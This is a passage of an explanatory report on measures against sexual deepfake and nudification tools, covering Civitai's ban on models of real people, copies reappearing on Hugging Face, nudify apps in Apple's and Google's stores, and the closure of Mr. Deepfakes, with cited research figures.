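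Even that would not have affected the copies on people's own computers or the many variants users had already trained from Stable Diffusion 1.5. Hugging Face could still have removed the new uploads under its own rules, whatever the licence allowed, but it left them up.

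## What happened when model-sharing sites banned models of real people?

Civitai was the main public source of adapters that let an image model draw a particular person. In May 2025, under pressure from payment firms, it banned every model of a real person and deleted at least 50,000 of them. By July a journalist had found more than 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face. The ban made these models harder to find, but nobody has measured whether people made fewer abusive images.

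### How an adapter targets one person

A LoRA adapter is small because it stores its corrections to the generator's large tables of numbers as pairs of much thinner tables, which the program multiplies together. Correcting a table of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers might take two thin tables, 1,000 by 8 and 8 by 1,000, which hold 16,000 numbers instead of a million. Training changes only the thin tables, until the generator can draw the person in the photos.

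Training is therefore quick, and someone has to do it only once for each victim. Anyone who downloads the file can then make as many pictures of her as they like without collecting photos or training a model themselves.

A user can train an adapter on non-sexual photos, such as red-carpet pictures, and load it into a generator that someone else has fine-tuned on pornography. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* (2025) reports that most of the celebrity adapters it examined had names or descriptions showing that their makers intended them for pornographic generators.

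### What researchers counted on Civitai

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted models of real people on Civitai and Hugging Face. For ethical reasons they generated no images and relied on the sites' names, tags and download figures. They first collected every Civitai model tagged "Celebrity" up to December 2024 and found 34,439, which had been downloaded 14.9 million times since the site launched in November 2022. Of the 100 most downloaded, 97 were of women. Some of the people depicted were barely public figures, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

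A few people did much of the uploading. One account had posted 975 of the models, while about half of the 2,804 uploaders had posted just one. Tips for all the models totaled about $1,500, or less than five cents per model, so they can't have been much of a motive.

The researchers then read the names and descriptions of 15,349 of the more popular variants of the Stable Diffusion and Flux models on Civitai and Hugging Face. Just over 2,000 were models of identifiable people, and 96% of those people were women. Civitai hosted about 1,900 of these models and Hugging Face fewer than 200, though the popularity cutoff for inclusion differed between the two sites.

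Few makers openly advertised a sexual purpose. Only 0.2% of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "nude", though 14.5% had the tag "sexy". Civitai's rules at the time help explain this, because they banned pictures of real people in "any mature or suggestive context" but not the models that could produce such pictures. A maker could comply by posting non-sexual example images, however people used the model after downloading it. Hawkins and colleagues suspect that many makers hid what their models were for.

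A second count supports the first. In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) used Civitai's "person of interest" flag to find 33,804 adapters of real people in January 2025, about 15% of all adapters on the site. After discarding uncertain cases, they identified 8,243 different people.

Civitai also let users commission a model by posting a "bounty", which others competed to fulfil. Bounties were paid in a virtual currency that users bought with real money. Soon after the feature launched in 2023, 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* reported a bounty for a model of a private person with no significant public presence online.

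*A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) covers all 4,847 publicly listed bounties from October 2023 to January 2025. A language model flagged possible requests for real people, and one researcher checked each of them. That left 323 requests, of which 289 were for women and 31 for men. The true number may be higher, because the model saw only the title and description of bounties with explicit images.

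Civitai rated 299 of the 323 requests "safe for work." But the ratings describe the example images, and an adapter made for an innocent request works equally well in a pornographic generator. Civitai was supposed to attach a notice to bounties for real people that allowed only work-safe images and told the person how to request removal. The notice mattered most on explicit requests, but it appeared on only 58% of them, compared with 86% of the safe-for-work ones.

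In August 2024 Civitai banned bounties for real people altogether. Ghosh and colleagues report that such requests persisted, but they don't compare the number of requests before and after the ban, so it may still have reduced them. They also describe four bounties that supposedly depicted the requester or the requester's spouse. In one, other users questioned the requester's ethics before he said that the woman in the pictures was his wife. Civitai had no way to check whether she had agreed.

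### How payment firms forced the ban

Civitai's earlier restrictions mostly applied to what people did on the site. After one 404 Media investigation, for example, it blocked prompts in its online generator that combined a celebrity's name with sexual terms. People who had downloaded an adapter could still use such prompts on their own computers.

Payment firms then began to object to Civitai's content. In spring 2025 the site stopped users from earning money from content depicting real people and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that the site had nonetheless lost its card processor and would pause card payments from 23 May.

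On 22 May Civitai announced that it was removing all models and images of real people. Its *Policy Update* (2025) called this "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and said the removal had to be finished that week. It also cited the EU's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, an American law signed days earlier.

Pressure from payment firms explains the ban better than the law does. Civitai had hosted models of real people for two and a half years, despite repeated press reports about abuse, and banned them within days of learning that it would lose card payments. The Take It Down Act requires sites to remove intimate images that people report, but Transformer noted two months later that neither the United States nor Britain had explicitly banned distributing the tools that make them.

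The ban covered models of any real person in any context, not just those used for sexual deepfakes. It applied even to fan art of Indiana Jones, because Harrison Ford played him. Satirists and abusers both lost their models. But the broad rule closed the loophole that makers had used, since moderators no longer had to guess the purpose of a model with non-sexual example images. Civitai said it was working with others on ways to verify consent, which might allow some models to return.

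### The move to Hugging Face

Civitai's users had started saving models earlier in May, when the site first signalled changes, and they organised the work on Discord. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that members downloaded models from Civitai and uploaded them to Hugging Face, some with a program that transferred them in batches. They gave the copies bland names such as "LORA" or "Test model" so that nobody could find them by searching Hugging Face for a celebrity. Users could find a copy by entering the model's old name or address on a separate website, which showed example pictures and a link.

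Users could also search the index by a file's digital fingerprint, a short code computed from its contents. Wagner and Cetinic had recorded the fingerprints of the deleted models and gave their list to the journalist, who used it to find the copies.

| Models of real people | Number | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Civitai models with the "Celebrity" tag (Hawkins and colleagues) | 34,439 | December 2024 |
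| Civitai adapters with the "person of interest" flag (Wagner and Cetinic) | 33,804 | January 2025 |
| Models deleted from Civitai after the ban (404 Media) | At least 50,000 | July 2025 |
| Deleted models found on Hugging Face (404 Media) | More than 5,000 | July 2025 |

The rise from 34,000 to 50,000 is plausible. Users added almost 2,400 "Celebrity" models in December 2024, and at that rate the total would have passed 45,000 by the time of the ban.

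The 5,000 are only the copies that one journalist found on one site, so dividing by 50,000 doesn't show what share of the models survived. Hundreds of people on Discord were still sharing and uploading more, and other models survived on people's own computers or on rival sites. Some models also had several copies, so the number of different models may be smaller than the number of files.

A tenth of the models could also account for much more than a tenth of the use. In the data from Hawkins and colleagues, the 100 most popular models made up 0.3% of the total but nearly 10% of downloads. If the archivists saved the most popular models first, as seems likely, users lost less than the count suggests.

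### Use after the ban

Evidence about what users did next is indirect. In *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, Maiberg (2025) expected the ban to significantly hamper the making of abusive images, "at least temporarily". Maiberg reported that people who made such images said the removal had hurt them, and that the archivists failed to back up thousands of models. Those who complained had no obvious reason to exaggerate the damage, but complaints from the first few days are weak evidence about the following year.

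Many users moved to a similar site, Tensor.Art, but 404 Media (2025) reported in July that Tensor.Art was also restricting sexual content and models of celebrities because of payment firms. This is more like the blocking of 53 piracy sites than the blocking of The Pirate Bay alone, because users also lost the obvious alternative. It probably made the models harder to get than Civitai's ban alone would have. Payment firms had less influence over the copies on Hugging Face, because people could download them for free.

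The ban could not affect copies that people had already downloaded. The most committed users could also still get the removed models. *From Celebrities to Anyone*, for example, describes 4chan users who shared links to an archive of them.

An archive can preserve only models made before the ban, so it can't supply one of a woman who was first targeted later. At December's rate, Civitai's users would have uploaded nearly 29,000 more models of real people in the following year. Some makers surely uploaded theirs elsewhere, but they had lost the site with the largest audience. The ban may therefore have helped people who were not yet targets more than those who already were.

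The ban did not cover sexual models that aren't based on a particular person. Wagner and Cetinic found that one of the 30 most downloaded adapters on Civitai in January 2025, with about 363,000 downloads, had a name that referred to nudification. People can use an adapter like that against anyone whose photo they have. After the ban, Kamachee and colleagues still listed Civitai among the few sites that distribute most variants of the models behind sexual AI videos.

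### Why a model is hard to judge by its file

Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, argue that AI models are among the hardest things platforms have had to moderate. A model is partly content, because it can reproduce material from its training data, and partly a tool that people can use in ways its maker never planned. Moderators can't tell whether an adapter makes sexual images by opening it, as they could by looking at a photo, because the file contains only numbers.

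In 2022, a YouTuber trained a language model called GPT-4chan on posts from a 4chan forum known for far-right hate and uploaded it to Hugging Face. The company had no content policy for such a case. Its chief executive first offered to keep the model up if its maker added warnings and disabled the one-click demonstration, but staff later blocked it completely. One user objected that "a model is a tool". Researchers could have used it to study toxic speech, but its maker had already used it to post more than 30,000 messages on 4chan.

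Moderators can read the uploader's description of a model, but the archivists' "Test model" labels show how easily uploaders can hide a model's purpose. Running the model is more reliable, but it takes computing power and the moderator has to guess which prompts to try. The moderator may also break the law if the model produces a sexual image of a child. Even with a clear picture of a face, the moderator can't tell whether it belongs to a real person unless that person is famous.

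Fingerprints avoid these problems for files that someone has already identified. Uploaders could evade a check by changing a single byte of a file, which changes its fingerprint, but the archivists had left thousands of files unaltered. Hugging Face could have asked Wagner and Cetinic for the same list that the journalist used. The difficulty that Gorwa and Veale describe applies to new and obscure models, but it doesn't excuse leaving up copies that an outsider had already found.

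### Hugging Face's response

Hugging Face's policy bans sexual content made without explicit consent. Hawkins and colleagues quote a version that also banned any content published without the consent of the people represented, a rule that would cover nearly every model in the archive. But in July 2025, 404 Media found nothing in the policy that explicitly banned models of real people. Hugging Face may have narrowed the rule by then, or the researchers and 404 Media may have read it differently.

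Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions. More than a week after the report, Transformer found the models still online. One, for making sexual images of an actress who looked like a teenager, had been up for almost five months. When Transformer sent the company a list of addresses, it removed only some of the models and did not ban the most prolific uploaders. A spokesperson said the team was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines, and invited people to report it. Hugging Face seems to have kept this approach. In November 2026, after Nvidia announced that it was buying the company, Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that the company had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks and left many similar ones up.

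Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety (2025), warned Hugging Face that Australians had downloaded models from the site and used them to make child abuse material, including images of real children. In response, Hugging Face changed its terms worldwide to require everyone who uploads a model to take steps to prevent its use for child sexual exploitation or pro-terrorist material. The company must enforce these terms when it learns of a breach, or eSafety can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

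The threat of a fine gives Hugging Face a stronger reason to act than a journalist's email does. But the new terms don't cover sexual images of adults, and most of the archived models are of adults. Hugging Face also has to enforce the terms only once it learns of a breach, so it has little incentive to look for one. eSafety has not reported how many models Hugging Face removed under the new terms.

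### Tools that don't need an adapter

By 2026, image-editing models could undress the person in a single photo, so many users no longer needed an adapter for each victim. Hugging Face stored these models and also ran them on its own computers through "Spaces", small web apps built by users that let visitors edit a photo in a browser without downloading anything.

*Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) reports three tests that AI Forensics, a European non-profit, ran on Hugging Face Spaces. The best-known result is that seven of nine leading image-editing tools undressed a woman in a picture. The researchers took the models behind the top Spaces in the image-editing category, using the site's default ranking, and gave each one an AI-generated picture of a woman with the same plain, undisguised six-word request. News reports called the nine the most popular or most used tools,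 but the default ranking sorts by "relevance", which may not match use. Nine is also a small sample, but it is enough to show that an ordinary visitor could easily find a tool that worked.

Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, points out that ChatGPT and Google's Gemini refuse such requests. But their safeguards are incomplete too. Ding and colleagues cite a WIRED report that people had used both to put women in bikinis.

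In the second test, AI Forensics looked for safeguards. It collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of task and used a language model to read the code of the nearly 500 that produce images or video. Only 3% checked their output for sexual content, and none checked the user's request or photo. The language model may have misread some of the code, but only very frequent errors would change the conclusion.

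For the third test, the researchers put up their own image-editing Spaces, with nothing to suggest a sexual use, and recorded what people asked for. Every visitor got an error message instead of a picture. In a week, the researchers collected 1,081 different requests, 73% of them sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% were to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the photo, who was a woman in 95% of those cases. Roughly 50 of the sexual requests (6.7%) targeted a minor.

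Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound, because openly sexual Spaces would attract more such requests. That is reasonable for Spaces overall, since they include nudifiers, but the figure could be too high for ordinary image editors. A visitor who got an error may have reworded the request and tried again, and both versions would be counted because the researchers removed only duplicates. People whom ChatGPT had refused also had more reason to try Hugging Face. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the photos showed real people.

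Recognisable public figures appeared in only 3.6% of the requests. Most of the models Civitai banned were of celebrities, so even a well-enforced ban on likenesses would do little for most of the people in these photos.

The report drew official attention within days. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that France's High Commissioner for Children referred Hugging Face to the European Commission, the French media regulator and a police unit for online crime. US Senator Maggie Hassan sent the company a list of questions, which the Joint Economic Committee (2026) published. According to her letter, Hugging Face had acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers used, but said it was not technically possible to filter requests or scan images across the whole platform.

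That may be true of a filter for every kind of app, since each Space handles text and images in its own way. But Hugging Face could test the apps instead of watching every request. On 5 August AI Forensics announced a prototype that automatically checks whether a Space can produce NCII, and said it had found such Spaces on the site. The prototype's rate of false positives matters a great deal on a platform with 1.5 million Spaces, but Hugging Face could start with the few hundred most popular image editors.

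Shutting down a Space would also do more than removing an adapter, because visitors to a Space don't need to download any files. Some could still get the underlying model and run it at home, but those without the hardware or skill would have to find another service.

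## Have app-store bans kept nudification apps out?

Apple and Google both ban apps that undress people in photos, yet testers found dozens of them in both companies' stores in January, April and October 2026. The companies removed many of the apps that journalists and researchers reported and blocked some of the most obvious search terms. Nobody has published figures showing whether people downloaded fewer nudifiers as a result.

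### What a store controls

Apple and Google have more power over an app than GitHub has over a repository. They review each app before the public can install it, then decide where it appears in search results, which search terms to suggest and whether to sell the developer advertising. They display age ratings that parents can use to block unsuitable apps. They also handle payments inside apps and keep up to 30%, according to the Tech Transparency Project's *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores* (January 2026).

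Apple's and Google's rules should also be easier to apply than GitHub's or Civitai's, which depend on whether a real person consented. Apple bans all "overtly sexual or pornographic material". Google bans sexual content and apps that "claim to undress people or see through clothing", even as a prank. A reviewer who sees an app produce a nude can therefore reject the app without finding out who is in the picture.

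Many apps load part of their content from the developer's own server, and the developer can change that content at any time after a store approves the app. App stores also can't remove a nudifier from the web or from the messaging service Telegram. Apple and Google may still handle some of the payments on Telegram. *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026), by ISD, a think tank that studies online harms, reports that most Telegram bots for making synthetic non-consensual intimate images accept Telegram Stars, a virtual currency that people can buy through either company's store.

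### Three rounds of tests

The watchdog group Tech Transparency Project investigated the stores three times in 2026. In January, its testers searched for words such as "nudify" and "undress" and tried dozens of the top results, plus others from a list supplied by the broadcaster CNBC. They uploaded AI-generated photos of women who don't exist, then told image and video apps to undress the woman and face-swap apps to put her face on a naked body. They used only free features, and also counted some apps whose home screens advertised templates for undressing women. One video app with more than 10 million downloads made a clothed woman dance topless after a two-sentence request. It was rated for ages 13 and up on Google Play and 9 and up in Apple's store.

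In April, the Tech Transparency Project's *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps* examined whether the stores were leading people to these apps. Using new accounts, testers typed in seven search terms, recorded the suggestions after each keystroke, and tried the first ten results. About 40% of the apps they tried from each store could show a woman nude or scantily clad. Both companies also ran ads for such apps in some of the results. When testers had typed only "AI NS", Apple suggested "image to video ai nsfw", a search that led to several more nudify apps.

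The October investigation, the Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026), used four accounts for a fictional 13-year-old boy, two in each store. One account in each pair had parental controls that allowed only apps rated for his age and required a parent to approve every download. Dozens of nudifiers were available to each account, even with the controls on. The group blames the age ratings, which rely on developers' descriptions of their own apps. A parent approving a download might have seen only an innocent-looking photo editor rated suitable for children. Google had said after the April tests that an outside body, the International Age Rating Coalition, sets the ratings on Google Play.

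| | January 2026 | April 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | "Nudify", "undress" and similar terms, plus a list from CNBC | 7 terms, first 10 results | 14 terms, first 15 results |
| Apps counted as nudifiers | 55 on Google Play, 47 in Apple's store (64 different apps) | 20 on Google Play, 18 in Apple's store | 135 in total |
| Downloads of those apps | 705 million | 483 million | 5.5 billion |
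| Revenue of those apps | $117 million | $122 million | $3.9 billion |

These counts don't show whether the problem grew. In October the testers used twice as many search terms as in April and looked further down the results, so they would probably have found more apps even if nothing in the stores had changed. The group also counts apps that will put a woman in a bikini but won't show her naked, so fewer apps make nudes than the totals suggest. Bikini images can still humiliate the person in them, and the group argues that apps that make them break Google's rule against apps that degrade people.

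### What lies behind the 5.5 billion downloads

The October download total equals about two downloads for every three people alive, so general-purpose apps probably account for most of it. The average app on the group's list had about 11 million downloads in January, about 13 million in April and 41 million in October. Revenue grew even more, to 33 times the January total, from about twice as many apps. New nudifiers are very unlikely to have earned that much in nine months.

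The choice of search terms is a better explanation. In October they included "AI photo editor", "AI video generator" and "AI photo to video", which people also use to find apps for brightening a holiday picture or animating a drawing. A few very popular editors could account for most of the downloads and revenue. The figures come from AppMagic, an analytics firm that estimates an app's downloads and revenue but can't tell what customers did with it, so the $3.9 billion is not an estimate of spending on fake nudes.

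The finding about children doesn't depend on these totals. A popular editing app that can make a fake nude of a classmate is as dangerous as an obscure one, and a teenager is more likely to have it already.

### Removing apps and repairing them

After the January investigation, Apple said it had removed 28 of the apps, although the group counted 27. Google removed 31. Each company removed more than half of the apps on its list. In April, Apple removed 15 apps and Google removed seven. In October, Google said it had again suspended apps and restricted related search terms.

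In each case the companies acted after outsiders identified the apps to them. 404 Media found that Apple had earlier removed three nudifiers only after receiving links to the apps and their advertisements.

Removing an app from a store stops new downloads there but doesn't delete it from phones that already have it. In October, the testers found that removed apps still worked on the test phones. Customers can keep making images as long as the developer keeps the service running.

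Fixing an app can affect those customers too. By April, three apps from the January list no longer produced nudes when the testers tried them again, though they still put the woman in a bikini. One of their developers said it was adding OpenAI's moderation tool to check requests and was also checking the finished images. A Polish company released a stricter Android version of its dress-up app on the day it replied to the group. Another developer, whose app used Grok to make images, said it had not known Grok could produce such extreme content and tightened the settings.

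A filter on the developer's server also applies to people who installed the app months earlier. For a developer with a legitimate business, a deadline to fix the app may therefore prevent more abuse than removal. In January, Apple warned some developers that it would remove their apps from the store unless they dealt with violations. This threat is less effective against developers who make their money from nudes, because a working filter would ruin their business.

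### Apps that hid their purpose from reviewers

On 2 November 2026, WIRED reported that AI Forensics, the non-profit that had tested Hugging Face's image editors, had investigated a network of more than 400 apps and web domains. Many were disguised as everyday services such as language lessons or workout coaching. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the researchers traced the network to Chinese developers and a company in Hong Kong.

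According to Bot Mutiny's *Network of 400+ Apps and Domains Posing as Pet Photo and Workout* (2026), a newly installed app sent the operator's server a unique identifier, the user's language and information about how the user had reached the app. The server's response determined whether the app showed its innocent version or its explicit one. Clicking an advertisement on Facebook or Instagram before downloading the app seems to have been one trigger for the explicit version. A user who did so could see a web page inside the app with dozens of pornographic templates for uploaded photos, while someone who found the same app by browsing the store, as a reviewer might, would see pet portraits.

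The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) reports in *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞* that AI Forensics found records of 444 apps, of which 27 were still on Google Play and 21 in Apple's store on 11 September. The researchers also identified more than 84,000 advertisements since January that fitted the network's pattern. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, says it banned the operator in 2025. If both accounts are right, the ban did not stop the operator from advertising.

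Apple told WIRED that the apps followed its rules during review and that the developers later replaced the web content the apps loaded. Apple removed 19 of them after WIRED supplied the relevant domains. Google had removed most of the apps it hosted before WIRED asked, and it did not comment.

In Apple's account, developers swap the content for everyone, which a second review a month later will catch. AI Forensics found a more complex trick, in which a server chooses a version for each user, so the second reviewer may see the pet portraits again. To catch that, Apple would have to install apps through their advertisements or look for hidden links between apps. The domains seem to have been a practical way to find such links, since Apple could act on 19 apps once it knew which web addresses to look for.

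### Apple's new rules

Apple changed its guidelines on 16 October 2026, three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked it for comment. In its announcement, Apple said that apps must "proactively prevent and remove" non-consensual intimate imagery, including images made with AI (Rijo, 2026, *Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery*). It also introduced guideline 2.5.19, against apps that behave differently after review than during it. Developers who break this rule risk losing the app and being expelled from Apple's developer programme, according to Rechsteiner (2026), in *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes*.

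Little of this was new, since Apple itself said that it had long prohibited both nudifiers and hidden features. In its *App Review Guidelines* (2025), Apple already threatened to expel anyone who tried to trick the review process. In June 2026, Apple had also warned that it could remove apps whose developers had no plan for dealing with content violations, according to MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026).

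The published guideline is also weaker than the announcement. It lists non-consensual intimate imagery as one of the "particular challenges" of apps that let users create or share content. Developers of these apps must filter objectionable material before users post it, provide a way to report it, be able to block abusive users, and publish contact details. The last three requirements make more sense for a social network than for an image editor. Someone who makes a fake nude in an editor can save it and send it through another app, so other users of the editor won't see it and can't report it.

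Google had also banned intimate deepfakes made without consent. *Ensuring Safety in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (Aquino, August 2026) called the rise of such images a new safety challenge for Google Play. Both companies already had the rules they needed, so the more important question is why they didn't enforce them.

### Why the stores missed so many apps

The Tech Transparency Project's testers found apps through ordinary searches, typed a plain request and often received a nude. Apple blames concealment, which explains the network of disguised apps but not most of the group's results. Some developers may have added the feature after approval or hidden it from reviewers, but Apple and Google could have repeated the same tests at any time.

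Another explanation is that general-purpose image editors are hard to judge. 404 Media's *Apple's Huge "Dual Use" Face Swap App Problem Is Not Going Away* describes face-swap apps that look harmless in Apple's store while their developers advertise sexual uses on other sites. Other apps don't advertise sexual uses. AppleInsider's *Deepfake nonconsensual porn apps are advertising in the App Store* describes one that let users upload an explicit video and put anyone's face on it. Apple was still running ads for it after responding to complaints about such apps.

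This explanation is weakened by the fact that reviewers can test what an app does and don't have to guess what its developer intended. Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swap apps by hand, according to Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores could be used*. They could make sexual fakes with 109 of them, and another 16 refused only some attempts. At most 30 apps refused every time. This is a poor result for the stores, but it suggests that a face-swap app can work without producing nudes. Apple and Google could require every image editor to pass a standard set of such tests, and repeat the tests after each update, which would be much easier than judging an adapter on Hugging Face.

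The earlier objection that nudity filters can't recognise consent also matters less here, because stores that ban all pornography don't need to know whether the person in a sexual image agreed to it. Bikinis are a harder case, since a clothes shop may have good reason to show them in its try-on app. The developer of one face-swap app from the January list said that Google had investigated the app and found that it complied with every policy. The Tech Transparency Project still objected to its bikini templates.

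Both companies take a share of what customers pay and sell advertising to the developers, and the group suspects that this is why enforcement is weak. San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, who had already sued nudification websites, wrote to Apple and Google in July 2026. Section 230, an American law, generally protects companies from liability for what other people post, and courts have often applied it to app stores. According to Malwarebytes' *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google’s profits*, Chiu is trying to get around this by focusing on the payments, on the reasoning that a company that takes a cut of each sale does more than host someone else's app. It is uncertain whether a court would accept this.

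The commission alone does not convincingly explain the companies' behaviour. Thirty percent of all the revenue on the January list would be about $35 million, shared between two of the world's richest companies over the lifetimes of 64 apps. Both companies also gave up some of that income when they removed apps that journalists had asked about. Avoiding the work of checking is a more plausible motive. Retesting apps after approval takes staff and time, while a missed nudifier does a store little harm until a journalist finds it. That would explain why so many removals followed press enquiries, although Google does find some apps without help, since it had earlier removed most of the disguised ones.

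### Did removals lower downloads?

People could find replacements for the removed apps in the same stores within minutes. In April, three months after the stores had removed dozens of apps, about four in ten of the results that the testers tried could still undress women or put them in revealing clothes.

Nudification apps had become slightly harder to find by October, when both stores blocked searches for "nudify", "undress", "deepnude" and "deepfake", and Apple also blocked "AI NSFW". This may discourage a curious teenager who tries only the obvious word. But the testers still found 135 apps using the remaining search terms, most of which were quite innocent.

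The Tech Transparency Project's download totals fell from 705 million in January to 483 million in April, but this isn't evidence that removals worked. Each figure adds up past downloads for a different list of apps, and removing an app from a store doesn't erase its past downloads. With monthly figures, researchers could check whether downloads of similar apps that stayed in the stores rose after a large removal. If those apps gained about as many downloads as the removed ones had been getting, most users had switched.

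Even that comparison would miss people who left the stores. Indicator's *Meta ran 4,000 more ads for AI nudifiers* examined more than 4,000 advertisements on Meta's platforms and found that most of the advertisers were promoting websites. Only three led to apps in Apple's or Google's store. These counts don't show how many people use the websites or apps, and an app that appears in store searches may need less advertising than a website. But if most customers do use websites, even a perfectly enforced store ban would not affect most of the misuse.

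## What did closing websites and banning nudification services achieve?

Mr. Deepfakes, the best-known site for sexual deepfakes, closed for good in May 2025. Over the next few months, people posted more of this material on other sites. Lawsuits and seizures have taken other websites offline, but the ten most visited nudification sites still drew more than 38 million visits in October 2026. The European Union's ban on such services took effect on 2 December 2026, too recently to know whether it works.

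### From Reddit to Mr. Deepfakes

Reddit banned r/deepfakes in February 2018 under public pressure and, as Ding and colleagues report, changed its site-wide rules to forbid "involuntary pornography". Mr. Deepfakes opened a week later, and many of the subreddit's members moved there.

We can't tell how many members gave up instead. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* reports that 1,880 people ever posted pictures or videos on Mr. Deepfakes. That is far fewer than the 90,000 subscribers of r/deepfakes, but most forum subscribers only view posts.

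*Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls MrDeepFakes the most prominent market for sexual deepfakes. The site also hosted a forum for people who made them. Having both in one place helped newcomers, but it also meant that a single supplier to the site could bring both down.

On 28 April 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. A week later, visitors to Mr. Deepfakes found a notice that a "critical service provider" had permanently ended its service and that lost data made it impossible to continue. 404 Media's *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet* reported that neither the provider nor its reason was known. The timing suggests that the new law influenced the provider, but nobody has confirmed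 this.

### Activity on other sites after the closure

Nobody has traced individual members of Mr. Deepfakes to other sites. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* offers the closest evidence, from 4chan and two sites that the researchers don't name because publicity would bring those sites visitors. For each site, the researchers calculated a weighted average of posting in sections for ordinary pornography that had closely followed posting in the deepfake section before the House vote. They used this average to estimate how the deepfake section would have grown if nothing had happened, and compared the estimate with actual posts through September 2025.

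| Section | What the researchers counted | Average weekly difference from the estimate | Rank of the change among all sections tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Website A, deepfakes | New contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Posts | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, AI-generated | New contributors | +11 | 1st of 56 |
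| Website B, fakes | Posts | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B, celebrities | Posts | −65 | 8th of 48 |

To test whether the changes could be due to chance, the researchers repeated the calculation for each ordinary section as if it had been the one affected, then ranked the results. The deepfake section on Website A departed further from its earlier pattern than any of the other 26 sections. The 4chan result is less certain, because a section would rank first out of ten by chance one time in ten.

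Most of the 4chan posts were probably about fake sexual images. The researchers read a sample of 1,000 posts that started threads on the requests board, and 86.1% were requests for such images, often of girlfriends, wives, colleagues or classmates.

The increases are too large to have come only from former members of Mr. Deepfakes. That site had collected 48,734 posts in seven years, or about 130 a week, and Website A alone gained more than five times as many. Website A's growth also began in mid-March, seven weeks before Mr. Deepfakes closed. The researchers suggest that users were anticipating the American law or reacting to a British deadline for websites to assess illegal content.

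Better tools are another possible cause. Image generators improved and spread during 2025, so AI images would probably have grown faster than ordinary pornography even if Mr. Deepfakes had stayed open. The study is therefore good evidence that the vote and the closure did not stop the growth of sexual deepfakes on these sites, but weaker evidence that they added to that growth. The study also ended before May 2026, when American law began to require platforms to remove images that victims report.

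### What 4chan and Reddit users did

*It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) draws on 282,154 comments from a recurring 4chan thread and 78,308 posts and comments from six Reddit forums. The data start on 9 June 2025, five weeks after Mr. Deepfakes closed, so they can't show which users came from that site. But they show that 4chan offered much of the same help as Mr. Deepfakes had. Guides posted with each new thread explained how to train an adapter and led readers to 156 ready-made adapters depicting 141 famous women.

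Users rarely made images for others on request. The researchers' software found answers to only 62 of 17,702 requests (0.4%), though it missed some replies. Anyone who wanted an image therefore had good reason to learn how to make one or to pay a nudification service. Of 71 named users who began posting images during the study, 40 had already interacted with someone who taught others.

Medeiros and colleagues therefore propose targeting the teachers. This is sensible, but the figure doesn't show that lessons turned people into creators. Named users wrote only about 4% of the comments, and people who post often are likely to meet a teacher whether or not they learn anything.

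Some experienced users moved their more extreme images to private groups on an encrypted messaging app, which they believed the Take It Down Act did not cover. Others saw no need to hide. In October 2025, one user asked whether the new law had led to any arrests, and another replied that it had not.

Seven years after banning r/deepfakes, Reddit was carrying advertisements for nudifiers. Medeiros and colleagues found 3,683 submissions that mentioned a commercial service. Two-thirds contained a referral link, which can earn the poster free credits, and only one submission mentioned consent. Mentions of the most heavily promoted service fell sharply in October 2025, when its operator reserved the right to cancel users' credits. Rewards seem to have driven much of the promotion, so a rule against referral schemes might reduce it.

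An article for USENIX, an association for computing researchers, helps explain why closing one site achieves so little. Most of the twenty nudification sites it examined paid commissions of up to 50%, and some let other people build new sites on the same service. Closing one of these new sites would leave the original service running.

### Traffic and suppliers

Indicator reported that ten leading nudification websites received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. One of them had 1.98 million visits, more than twice its monthly average from December 2024 to May 2025. That site gained about a million visits, but the ten sites together gained only about 400,000, so the other nine probably lost traffic overall. When one site's traffic falls, its customers may therefore just have moved to a competitor.

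Mainstream companies still provided services to these sites. Five of the ten used Cloudflare, and six accepted Google accounts. 404 Media described work by researchers who searched Google, Yahoo and Bing for three obvious terms and found a route to a nudification tool within the first 20 results on each.

Payment firms can also withdraw, as they did from Civitai, but *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* cites research showing that services often turn to cryptocurrency or other sources of income. A nudifier may still lose some customers with each switch, since a teenager with a bank card may not know how to buy cryptocurrency.

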